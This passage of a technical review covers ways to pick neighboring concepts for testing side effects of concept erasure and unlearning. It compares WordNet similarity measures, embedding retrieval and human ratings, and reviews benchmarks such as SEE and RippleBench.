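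A designer can define a neighborhood from WordNet's is-a links. The concept directly above the target is its parent, and the concepts directly below are its children. Siblings share a parent, and cousins share a grandparent. If the target is "poodle", the parent is "dog", the siblings are other kinds of dog, and the cousins might include kinds of wolf. Kutuzov and colleagues count an average of 36 synsets within two links of a noun, which is few enough to test. Some tests of concept erasure, including EraseBench and NetFive, already depend on WordNet indirectly because they draw on ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet.

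### Measuring distance in a hierarchy

The simplest measure is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two concepts. Siblings are always two links apart, and cousins are always four.

Wu–Palmer similarity also takes account of depth, which is the number of links between a concept and the top of the hierarchy. If c is the lowest ancestor that concepts a and b share, their similarity is

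sim(a, b) = 2·depth(c) / [len(a, c) + len(b, c) + 2·depth(c)],

where len is path length. As a toy example, suppose two dog breeds at depth 14 share a parent at depth 13. Each is one link from the parent, so their similarity is 26/28, or about 0.93. Two siblings at depth 4 would have a similarity of only 6/8, or 0.75. The formula therefore treats siblings low in the hierarchy, such as two breeds of dog, as more alike than siblings near the top, such as two broad kinds of object.

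The table applies both measures to other neighbors of the same imaginary breed.

| Neighbor of a breed at depth 14 | Depth of shared ancestor | Path length | Wu–Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, at depth 15 | 14 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Parent, at depth 13 | 13 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Sibling | 13 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Cousin | 12 | 4 | 0.86 |
| A distant animal, also at depth 14 | 7 | 14 | 0.50 |

Both measures produce many ties. If the breed has 20 siblings, all of them score 0.93, and a designer who wants the ten closest has no basis for choosing between them.

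Other measures add word counts from a body of text. The linguist Philip Resnik defined p(c) as the probability that a noun in the text refers to concept c or to anything below it. Each mention of a nickel, for example, also counts as a mention of a coin. The information content of c is −log p(c), so a rare, specific concept has more of it than a common, general one. Resnik's similarity is the information content of the lowest shared ancestor:

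sim(a, b) = −log p(c).

A nickel and a dime share the ancestor "coin", while a nickel and a credit card share only "medium of exchange", which is broader and so gives a lower score. But every pair with the same lowest shared ancestor gets the same score. Money and credit come out exactly as similar as a dime and a credit card. Dekang Lin's measure avoids this by also counting how specific the two concepts are:

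sim(a, b) = 2 log p(c) / [log p(a) + log p(b)].

Suppose each of the two breeds accounts for one noun in 10,000 and their parent for one in 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, the similarity is (2 × 3)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. If the parent were broader and accounted for one noun in 100, the similarity would be 0.5, although the breeds would still be two links apart. If every step down the hierarchy reduces the probability by the same factor, Lin's measure gives the same result as Wu–Palmer.

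These formulas all compare word senses, so a program given two words has to choose a sense for each. Programs usually score every pairing of their senses and keep the highest score.

### Agreement with human ratings

Budanitsky and Hirst compared five WordNet measures with two sets of human ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 on 65 noun pairs that 51 people had rated for similarity of meaning, and from 0.74 to 0.85 on 30 of those pairs that another 38 people had rated. When Resnik had ten more people rate nearly the same pairs, an individual's ratings correlated with the earlier averages at 0.88, so the measures match average human ratings nearly as well as one person's ratings do.

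However, these tests are easy because they include many near-synonyms, such as "gem" and "jewel", and many unrelated pairs, such as "noon" and "string". A measure can get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. Choosing neighbors requires finer distinctions, and measures based on WordNet sometimes get these badly wrong. People rated the similarity of "furnace" and "stove" at 3.11 out of 4, and that of "furnace" and "implement" at 1.37. Lin's measure reverses the order, giving 0.13 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second, and the WordNet path from "furnace" to "stove" is also longer than the path from "furnace" to "implement". Budanitsky and Hirst themselves call such small sets of ratings inadequate.

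Correlations are lower on SimLex-999, where most pairs are associated words, whether or not they are similar. For its 666 noun pairs, Kutuzov and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 for path length and 0.47 for Wu–Palmer. Jiang and Conrath's measure, which turns the probabilities used in Lin's into a distance, reached 0.49. Two older sets of word embeddings did worse, with 0.45 for word2vec and 0.40 for GloVe. All of these are below the average correlation between two human raters, which was 0.67 over the whole of SimLex.

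A measure can also agree well with human ratings without being the most useful for a task. Budanitsky and Hirst planted errors in newspaper articles by replacing words with similarly spelled ones, such as "case" with "cage". A program then used each measure to look for words unrelated to anything nearby. Jiang and Conrath's measure worked best, although a path-based measure by Leacock and Chodorow had the highest correlation with the 65 human ratings. When the program searched one paragraph at a time, the F-score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.25 for Jiang and Conrath's measure and 0.18 for Leacock and Chodorow's. The measure that best predicts side effects could likewise differ from the one that best predicts ratings.

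### What the hierarchy gets wrong

Path length counts every link as the same distance. WordNet has one link from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna" and one from "white elephant" to "possession", but the second pair is much further apart in meaning. The editors also divide some areas, such as biological species, much more finely than others. A designer who takes everything within two links will therefore get close neighbors in one part of the hierarchy and loosely related items in another. Lin's measure reduces this problem but needs reliable word counts, and most texts don't mark which sense of a word the writer meant. If a program counts words without working out their senses, each "nickel" adds to the count for both the metal and the coin.

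Word senses also cause problems for the links, because WordNet distinguishes more meanings than people reliably can. Boyd-Graber, Fellbaum and colleagues (2006), in *Adding Dense, Weighted Connections to WordNet*, cite an experiment in which people choosing a word's dictionary sense in context matched the expert answer only 74% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring pair of senses doesn't always help. For "atom" and "carbon", Jiang and Conrath's measure scored highest when "atom" meant a tiny piece of anything, so a designer who followed it would get the neighbors of the wrong meaning.

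The links also don't record typicality, since robins and penguins are both simply birds. Measures based on word counts recover a little of it. When Lin's formula compares a robin with "bird", their lowest shared ancestor is "bird" itself, so scores differ between birds only with how often the text mentions each one. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (Renner, Denis and colleagues, 2023) found that this measure predicted typicality ratings about as well as its best method based on the language model BERT. Combining the two raised the correlation to just above 0.5, which is still a weak substitute for collecting typicality ratings.

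WordNet also largely omits relatedness. Boyd-Graber and colleagues, who include members of WordNet's own team, point out that no link connects tulips to Holland or sweaters to wool. Because the parts of speech have separate networks, "traffic" also has no link to "congested" or "stop". The researchers had 20 Princeton students rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly one synset brings another to mind, for 120,000 random pairs drawn from 1,000 common synsets. These ratings correlated with path length at only 0.13 for nouns and 0.05 for verbs, partly because two-thirds of the pairs got a zero from every rater, which left little variation to predict. Pairs with low WordNet similarity did reliably get low ratings, so WordNet was better at ruling out neighbors than at finding them.

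Adding part-of links brings in some related items but also some strange ones. Budanitsky and Hirst tested a measure that uses these links, and it rated "automobile" and "cushion" as closely related, although people gave the pair only 0.97 out of 4. The measure linked the two words because a car has a suspension, the suspension has shock absorbers, and "cushion" is another word for a shock absorber.

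Finally, many targets have no useful place in WordNet. It is closer to a dictionary than an encyclopedia, so it includes some famous people and places but omits minor figures such as Benedetto Varchi and facts such as his birthplace. It is also little help with behaviors. "Flattery" has a synset, but its position among the nouns doesn't show which other habits might change if developers trained a chatbot to flatter users less. Wikidata, which CounterFact uses, covers people and events much better.

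### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a test for concept erasure around their own hierarchy. Their Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, or SEE, starts with 79 objects from MS-COCO, a collection of labeled photographs, in 11 broad classes such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Below each object are versions of it with up to three attributes: size (small, medium or large), color (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Since each attribute can also be absent, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all.

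The hierarchy determines which concepts the model should lose and which it must keep. If the target is "cup", the model should stop drawing cups and everything below them in the hierarchy, such as red cups, but must still draw everything else, including wine glasses and bicycles. The researchers applied six erasure methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion and made four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model. They classified the images with CLIP and checked them with three visual question-answering models, using questions like "Is there a car in the image?" Preserve accuracy is the share of must-keep prompts for which the requested concept appears.

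A separate test covers attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object moves to another object. For example, after "couch" is erased, the model is given the prompt "an image of a large couch and a donut". The same checkers then look for a large donut, although the prompt describes only the couch as large. The table shows the results measured with CLIP, as percentages.

| Model | Erased concepts that still appear | Preserve accuracy | Attribute appears on the other object |
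|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Every method did considerable damage. Even UCE, which barely hurt the neighbors in EraseBench, lost 25 points here. The two benchmarks use different prompts and targets, and it isn't clear which difference matters most, but a developer could reach opposite conclusions about UCE depending on which benchmark they ran. The more a method damaged must-stay concepts, the more it leaked attributes. Saha and colleagues also found that erasing a broad class often doesn't stop a model from drawing members of that class.

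The researchers measured the distance between the target and each tested concept in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two prompts. The other was the number of attributes one must add, remove or replace to turn the target into the tested concept. Going from "red car" to "small blue car", for instance, takes two changes. By both measures, preserve accuracy rose with distance from the target. For example, erasing "cup" reduced CLIP's recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% for the four methods tested. These drops were 11 to 18 points larger than the same methods' average drops across all must-stay concepts.

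This is evidence that closeness matters, but not that closeness in the hierarchy does, because neither measure counts is-a links between objects. CLIP's embeddings also aren't independent of the model under test, since Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. The broad classes mix similarity with relatedness. "Furniture" includes potted plants and toilets, and "indoor" groups teddy bears with scissors and toothbrushes rather than with real bears. If erasing "bear" damaged teddy bears, an average over the animal class would miss it.

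Some of the damage spread across the hierarchy to objects that shared an attribute with the erased one. After erasing "green broccoli", the models could no longer draw a green handbag, although broccoli is a food and a handbag is an accessory. Erasing "large bed" interfered with a red clock, which shares neither class nor attribute with the bed. These are single examples, but the leakage results are systematic. Saha and colleagues report the most leakage for size, where the wrong object had the attribute in 67% to 76% of cases, but the unedited model already scored 55%, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether a donut in a picture is large. Leakage increased more for color, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

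The researchers traced leakage to attention. In one image from a model with "bench" erased, the influence of the word "wooden" shifted from the bench to a bird, which came out wooden. The test therefore needs some prompts that also mention the target, as it does for edited language models.

### Lexicographers' distinctions and people's judgments

Comparing concepts in an ontology takes much less time than collecting human ratings. Kutuzov and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to compare one noun with all the others using a path-based measure, while people would need thousands of hours to rate every pair of THINGS objects. Unlike human ratings, an ontology also makes the relation between concepts explicit. If a team reports that its test used all siblings of "poodle" in a certain version of WordNet, another team can reconstruct the list and dispute it.

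Calculations with the formulas can be hard to repeat. Budanitsky and Hirst had to abandon one measure because it depended on the details of an earlier version of WordNet. When other researchers repeated their comparison with human ratings, some of the correlations differed markedly.

Is-a links can also help label which concepts should change after an edit, but similarity ratings can't. A rating of 9 out of 10 for a poodle and a dog doesn't show whether poodles should disappear when a developer erases dogs. The is-a link does, because every poodle is a dog. If the developer erases only poodles, the model should still draw dogs, but a test should accept any other breed. Is-a links work best for concept erasure, because a link between two nouns seldom determines which answers a fact edit should change.

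The case against ontologies is strongest when designers use them to rank neighbors. WordNet's editors decide whether two words are synonyms or whether one is a kind of the other, and people don't necessarily notice that distinction. WordNet lists "gem" and "jewel" as synonyms but a voyage as a kind of journey, so Lin's measure gives 1.00 for the first pair and 0.74 for the second. In the smaller set of ratings, people rated both pairs 3.84 out of 4.

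People's word associations also predict similarity ratings better than WordNet does. *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (2020) compared word vectors from three sources with all of SimLex-999. The best vectors from word associations correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.51 for the best from WordNet and 0.49 for the best from ordinary text. The associations had an advantage because they and the ratings both came from people, but that is also the reason to want such data if human similarity turns out to predict damage.

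An ontology for a single field may define the neighborhood better than a general one. In 1989 Roy Rada and colleagues searched medical articles with surprisingly good results by counting links in MeSH, then a hierarchy of 15,000 medical terms. Budanitsky and Hirst attribute part of this success to the narrow subject, which keeps the links fairly uniform. A developer who wants a model to unlearn a medical topic could therefore take neighbors from MeSH with more confidence than from WordNet.

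For everyday objects, a designer could use WordNet to list the candidates and then ask people to rank them. Comparing a poodle with 20 sibling breeds takes only 20 judgments per person, and the ratings would break ties between breeds that are equally close in the hierarchy.

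## Can embedding neighbors stand in for human judgments?

Psychologists have collected similarity ratings mainly for everyday concepts, and WordNet leaves out most people and facts. Embedding models avoid these gaps by converting any text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so a developer can compare Benedetto Varchi with everyone else on Wikipedia without collecting any ratings. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a large side-effect test from embedding neighbors and checked the neighbors against people's judgments. People agreed with the broad order of the neighbors, but the study provides much less evidence about the closest ones.

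### From vectors to neighbors

Many embedding models learn by contrast. Training moves the vectors of two texts with the same meaning closer together and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "cat" is (3, 4), "lynx" is (4, 3) and "lighthouse" is (5, 0), the cosine between "cat" and "lynx" is 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine between "cat" and "lighthouse" is 15/25, or 0.6. Doubling both numbers in the "lynx" vector would not change its cosine with "cat", because the cosine depends only on the directions of the vectors.

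To find a neighborhood by top-k retrieval, a program calculates the cosine between the target and every candidate and keeps the k highest. Rinberg and colleagues' program can search all of English Wikipedia this way and return the 1,000 nearest articles in less than a second. Cosines also rarely tie exactly, whereas path length in WordNet puts every sibling of "poodle" at the same distance from it.

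### An outside model or the tested model

Designers can get the vectors from a separate embedding model or from the model they plan to modify. In the second case, they run each item through the model before modifying it and record the activations in one layer.

The tested model's own vectors have a clearer link to damage, because items that produce similar activity depend on the weights in similar ways. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked this out for a simple linear model that unlearns one example by training to raise its error. They compared it with a model retrained without the example. The expected extra squared error on another item q is approximately

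c·(x_q·x_f)²,

where x_q and x_f are the vectors of q and the forgotten example, and c is the same for every q. If all vectors have the same length, an item with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten example suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.3. Image classifiers are far from linear, but Dolgova and Stich found that their predictions also differed most from a retrained model's on images close to the forgotten ones.

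Developers can use these distances to protect vulnerable items. *What Should LLMs Forget* trained more often on the retained items nearest to the forget set. This raised the score on questions about the target's neighbors from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The distances hardly changed during training (the rankings of retained items at different stages correlated at 0.998), so calculating them once, before unlearning, was enough.

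The researchers used Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the forget set varies a lot. It separated the forget set from retained items better than cosine similarity or Euclidean distance did. This comparison only tested how well each distance separates the two sets, so a different distance might still predict damage better.

Using the tested model's vectors has a drawback because each model is then tested on different items. Suppose two developers each test a model on the 100 items nearest the target in that model's embeddings, and one model loses 5 points while the other loses 10. The second intervention may have been more destructive, or the second model's neighbors may have been closer to the target. A developer who used the same distances to choose which items to protect would also underestimate the side effects.

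An outside embedding model gives everyone the same list, but it may miss items that the tested model processes alike. Either list can also miss items with high gradient similarity to the target, meaning that training on either one pushes the model's parameters in a similar direction.

Simple comparisons of the data can also help predict damage before an intervention. Su and colleagues found that the best predictors compared the forget data with the test data, while properties of the forget data alone were less useful. The strongest predictors included the similarity between the two sets' average vectors and comparisons of their vocabulary and text length, so closeness in meaning was probably not the only factor.

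### The retain-similar set

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues built a test set from a model's own vectors. They trained an image classifier on 40,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, birds and ships, then had it unlearn 5,000 chosen at random. They matched each forgotten photograph with the retained photograph of the same class whose vector in the original model was closest by cosine similarity. Some forgotten photographs shared a match, so the "retain-similar" set contained 4,575 images.

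The baseline method resets the 30% of the model's weights that matter most to the forgotten images, then trains them again on the retained images. The researchers' method also accounts for how much each weight matters to the retained images. They compared both with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy fell below the retrained model's.

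| Images tested | Baseline | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-similar set | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| All retained images | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| New images | 2.58 | 0.64 |

The new method did better on the retain-similar set, but only by about 12 images out of 4,575. More surprisingly, the baseline did less damage to the most similar images than to retained images as a whole. (The paper's discussion gives 0.49 for the similar images, but its results table gives 0.31.) Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that images with many close neighbors are easy to relearn from shared features, while unusual images are harder to recover.

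The experiment's design may also explain this result. The second round of training used every retained image, including all 4,575 in the test, so the test measured how well the model relearned images it saw again. When the researchers used only 10,000 retained images in that round, the baseline fell short by 16.9 points on the retain-similar set and 19.9 points on all retained images. The forgotten images also came from all ten classes in their usual proportions, so most retained images probably had a forgotten one fairly close by. A nearest-neighbor test is more informative when the forgotten data occupies one part of the embedding space, as a single topic or concept usually does.

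### How RippleBench measures distance and damage

RippleBench uses an outside embedding model and reports damage as a curve over distance. Its first definition is the knowledge-delta, the change in a model's performance on a concept c:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c).

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the modified one, and U is a measure of performance, such as the share of questions about c that the model answers correctly. If a model answers four out of five questions about vaccines correctly before unlearning and three out of five afterwards, the knowledge-delta for vaccines is 0.2.

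The second definition is the semantic distance d(c, c′) between the target c and another concept c′. It can be any non-negative number, and it doesn't have to be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. A designer could therefore use embeddings, links in a database or human ratings. The ripple curve is the average knowledge-delta at each distance x:

R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x.

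Rinberg and colleagues built the test from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the topic of each question, such as *Bacillus anthracis* for a question about anthrax toxin, which produced 584 seed topics. The researchers then used an embedding model, bge-base, to retrieve the 1,000 Wikipedia articles nearest to each topic. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them. Finally, the researchers gave the questions to models before and after unlearning and averaged the knowledge-deltas at each distance. The benchmark has 352,961 different questions, with roughly 2,600 to 2,750 at each rank.

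One weakness of the questions, which Claude wrote, is that the correct answer is B or C in 82% of them. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between the original and modified models, because both answer the same questions. But it could matter if unlearning makes a model favor one letter. A model that always answered C would score 44%, while one that always answered A would score 10%.

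### Eight unlearning methods

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With every method, accuracy fell most on topics close to the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered at varying speeds as distance increased. ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, recovered smoothly. GradDiff, which raises the error on the forget set while limiting it on the retain set, caused a steep loss at all distances. So did TAR, which is designed to stop people from restoring the knowledge by further training. Rinberg and colleagues report that earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU found only minimal losses.

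The researchers report that all eight methods reduced accuracy even on topics far from the target, although two of them, RR and PB&J, stayed close to the original model there. But an article far from one seed topic may be close to another. The models had unlearned a whole field, so an article ranked 400th from anthrax might be 5th from influenza, and any damage to it would appear at both ranks. Because an article can be a neighbor of many seed topics, each question counts nearly eight times on average, often at different distances. Some of the apparent long-range damage may therefore be short-range damage from another seed. The researchers mention the option of counting each article only at its smallest distance, which would show more clearly how far damage reaches.

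Accuracy also fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on the nearest RippleBench questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think unlearning mainly suppresses particular questions and wordings and leaves much of the underlying concept in place. They acknowledge that poorly chosen neighbors could contribute to the gap, since unlearning a pathogen shouldn't affect unrelated questions that the search retrieved by mistake.

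To test whether the curves depend on the model, the researchers also ran ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and another method, RMU, on Zephyr-7B. Each method's curves were nearly identical across models, so they concluded that the shape depends mainly on the method. They tested the other six methods only on Llama. The results still give some support for using outside embeddings, because one set of distances produced similar curves for four models with different internal representations.

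### What people thought of the neighbors

Rinberg and colleagues then ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 workers. Because most people know little about toxins or viruses, they used an easier subset of the biology material and also built a second benchmark from 100 familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and World War II.

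The first experiment tested the order of the neighbors. Workers saw a base topic and two of its neighbors and were asked, "Which of these two topics is more closely related to the base topic?" They could also answer that the topics were equally related or that they didn't know. The two neighbors always came from different bands of rank, with six bands ranging from 1–10 to 500–1,000.

| Answer | Familiar topics | Biology topics |
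|---|---|---|
| The neighbor with the closer rank | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| The neighbor with the more distant rank | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Equally related | 21.3% | 16.8% |
| Don't know | 18.4% | 6.7% |

Among workers who chose one of the two neighbors, 71% agreed with the retrieval order for familiar topics and 81% for biology topics. Agreement was 85% to 97% when one neighbor was in the top ten and the other was far away. It fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, when both were far away, for example one in the band from 100 to 250 and the other beyond 500. The answers were split among 15 pairs of bands, so each pair's percentage comes from about 50 answers at most.

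These results support comparing damage across broad distance bands. People would generally agree that the top ten articles are closer to the target than those beyond rank 500. But they would not reliably agree that an article at rank 600 is closer than one at rank 900, so small changes in the distant part of a ripple curve mean little.

The two neighbors never came from the same band, so the experiment can't show whether the order within the top ten is right, which a designer with room for only five neighbors would need to know. The workers also judged relatedness rather than similarity. For a cup, they could reasonably have chosen coffee over a mug, so their agreement with the embeddings doesn't show that embedding neighbors match human similarity judgments. It also doesn't reveal systematic differences between people and models.

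The experiment also didn't test for asymmetry, since workers never saw a pair with the neighbor and the base topic reversed. Rank can be very asymmetric even though cosine similarity is the same in both directions. For example, the nearest article to a rare virus might be influenza, while hundreds of articles are closer to influenza than the rare virus is. Human ratings show little asymmetry of any kind, and Corter found that crowding had no effect on them, so rank probably exaggerates the differences between directions.

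The other three experiments tested the questions and topics. Workers answered 71% to 76% of questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts, compared with 46% to 48% without them. Accuracy didn't change much with distance from the base topic. If questions about close topics had been harder, their difficulty could have been mistaken for damage in the ripple curves. Workers also matched articles to their topics 85% to 90% of the time and questions to their topics 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

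None of the experiments compared people's answers with the damage to a model, so they can't show whether human judgments would predict damage better or worse than the embeddings do, even for the topics in the benchmark.

### Wrong senses and crowded regions

Rinberg and colleagues list the nearest neighbors of several seed topics, including these two.

| Rank | 2001 anthrax attacks | Agent Orange |
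|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthrax weaponization | Agent Orange (album) |
| 2 | Bruce Edwards Ivins | Citrus Red 2 |
| 3 | *Bacillus anthracis* | Rainbow Herbicides |
| 4 | 2003 ricin letters | 1975 LaGuardia Airport bombing |
| 5 | 1995 France bombings | Orange (word) |
| 6 | 2000 millennium attack plots | Blood orange |
| 7 | 23andMe data leak | Orange (colour) |

The list for the anthrax attacks is mostly sensible, but it mixes similarity with relatedness. The ricin letters were a similar event, while Bruce Ivins was a person connected with the attacks. A designer who wanted to know which kind of neighbor is damaged more would have to separate the two kinds by hand.

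The list for Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in the Vietnam War, is much worse. Only Rainbow Herbicides, the group of chemicals it belongs to, is clearly related. The album has the same name, and the fruit and the color share only the word "orange". If a model unlearned the herbicide but kept its knowledge of the album and blood oranges, the test would show little damage at the closest distances, even if the model had lost all its knowledge of other herbicides.

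The researchers chose this unusually bad example to illustrate the problem. In their manual review, fewer than 1% of topics produced surprising matches. But a developer who edits one fact depends on a single list, which could be bad even when the average over 584 topics is good.

The same neighbor rank can also reflect different degrees of relatedness for different topics. Wikipedia has so many articles about viruses and disease that the 400th neighbor of influenza may still be closely related to it. For the Hadza people of Tanzania, the 50th neighbor may be off topic. A test that takes the nearest 100 articles would therefore miss many articles closely related to influenza and include many that have little to do with the Hadza.

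Using cosine similarity instead of rank reduces this problem, and Rinberg and colleagues use it for their main results. The designer must then choose a cutoff instead of a number of neighbors. Dolgova and Stich offer a practical way to set a neighborhood's size. They copy the model, apply one training step that raises its error on the forget set, and see which bands of similarity lose the most accuracy. This shows roughly how far the first damage spreads, but it makes the neighborhood depend on the tested model again.

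### How much depends on the embedding model

An outside embedding model gives everyone the same neighbors only if everyone uses the same model. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the distances that different embedding models gave to the same pairs of texts. They grouped the pairs by distance in one model, then measured the correlation between the two models' distances within each group. The correlation was above 0.8 for the closest pairs and close to zero for distant ones. This matches the human study, in which people and embeddings also stopped agreeing once both neighbors were far away. It is another reason to treat all distant items as one group.

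Embedding models that agree on short distances may still produce different lists of neighbors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the ten passages that different embedding models retrieved for the same query and found little overlap between most models, even when the models scored high on a measure of overall similarity. Chen and colleagues found more consistent results for the first few neighbors than for longer lists. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until the disagreement is better understood, a designer could compute the damage score with two or three embedding models and report how much it changes.

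Embeddings also capture broad subjects better than fine distinctions. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) tested this on 1.6 million scientific papers. It used citations, which record the earlier work that researchers considered relevant, to group papers into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas. For example, X-ray studies of a certain kind of young star formed a separate agenda from ultraviolet studies of the same stars. With four embedding models, 45% to 52% of a paper's ten nearest neighbors were in the same sub-field, but only 15% to 21% shared its agenda.

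Those percentages are far above chance, and some of the shortfall was unavoidable because many papers had fewer than ten possible matches. The average agenda had 19 papers, excluding papers that stood alone, and fewer than half of all the papers were in the search pool. But using a much larger version of one model improved the result for agendas by only 3 to 5 points. If a developer wants a model to unlearn one line of research and keep the others in the same sub-field, embedding neighbors may not distinguish that line from the others.

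Designers can improve a list by adding other criteria. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a procedure for image generators. It starts with the Wikipedia titles nearest to the target by cosine similarity, then removes abstract concepts and those with few page views. For each remaining concept, it generates ten images and averages their CLIP vectors, then ranks the concepts by how close their averages are to the target's. The ranking uses appearance directly, which suits concept erasure, but the page-view filter again favors famous items over close ones.

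For language models, the simplest improvement would be to have people check the nearest neighbors. Anyone who knows that Agent Orange is a herbicide can remove the album, the fruit and the color in a few seconds. Checking the ten nearest neighbors of all 584 seed topics would take 5,840 decisions, which is less than the 7,140 ratings one person would have to make to cover every pair of 120 animals.

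## Where do human and model similarity diverge?

If a model grouped concepts exactly as people do, a designer could choose neighboring concepts from human ratings or from the model's internal vectors and get the same test. Recent language models come fairly close to people's similarity judgments for common words and objects, but do worse on color, slang and fine subcategories. A model's answers about similarity can also differ a good deal from the distances between its internal vectors.

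### Three ways to compare people with models

The simplest way to compare human and model similarity is to correlate ratings. People rate how similar the two words in each pair are, researchers compute the model's similarity for the same pairs, and a rank correlation of 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order.

A second way uses the odd-one-out task. The model's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the same item as a person did. Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits the highest possible score. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 THINGS triplets and concluded that no model could match more than about 67.2% of individual choices. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

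The third way is representational similarity analysis. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses it alongside odd-one-out scores. Researchers make one table of people's similarity judgments for every pair of items and another of the model's similarities, then correlate the two. They usually correlate by rank, because a rating of 8 out of 10 and a cosine of 0.8 aren't on the same scale. Here is an invented example with four photographs.

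| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Model's cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, lynx | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cat, goldfish | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Lynx, goldfish | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Cat, lighthouse | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Lynx, lighthouse | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Goldfish, lighthouse | 0 | 6 | 0.8 | 2 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ is 1 − 120/210, or 0.43. All the disagreement comes from the goldfish and the lighthouse, which the model might put close together because both photographs contain a lot of blue water. The correlation alone doesn't reveal this.

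A high correlation can also hide mistakes among the closest neighbors. Most pairs in a large table are dissimilar, so a measure can score well just by telling broad groups apart, as with the WordNet measures.

### Stated and internal similarity

Researchers can ask a model which items are similar, or they can measure the distances between its vectors. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) did both with 48 objects from THINGS in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They had two open models choose the odd one out of each triplet of objects, and they calculated cosines between the models' vectors for the objects. The table shows the correlations between the resulting similarities.

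| Model | Stated and internal | Stated and human | Internal and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, a language model | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL, which also takes images | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were much closer to people's judgments than its vectors were. Part of this gap may exist because Du and colleagues took the vectors from the part of the model that processes images, while its answers also depended on the part that processes language. Llama's vectors were averages from its last layer, and another layer might have given a different result.

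A developer who needs a cheap substitute for human raters would therefore do better to ask a model how similar items are than to measure the distances between its vectors, at least with models like Qwen2-VL. But the model's answers poorly predict which items lie close together inside it. If damage depends on internal distance, a test set based on those answers could miss the damage.

Internal similarity also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999. The correlation was 0.705 using the cosine between two vectors and 0.771 using the rank correlation between their numbers.

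### Where agreement is high

To get those vectors, Xu and colleagues gave the model a definition and recorded its internal activity just before it produced the matching word. A definition avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat". The prompt also contained example definitions paired with their words, and adding more of them improved the match with human ratings. With 72 examples, the correlation with SimLex reached 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older set of word embeddings.

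This is close to what one person would achieve. Two SimLex raters correlate at 0.67 on average, so one rater should correlate with the average of 50 others at about 0.8.

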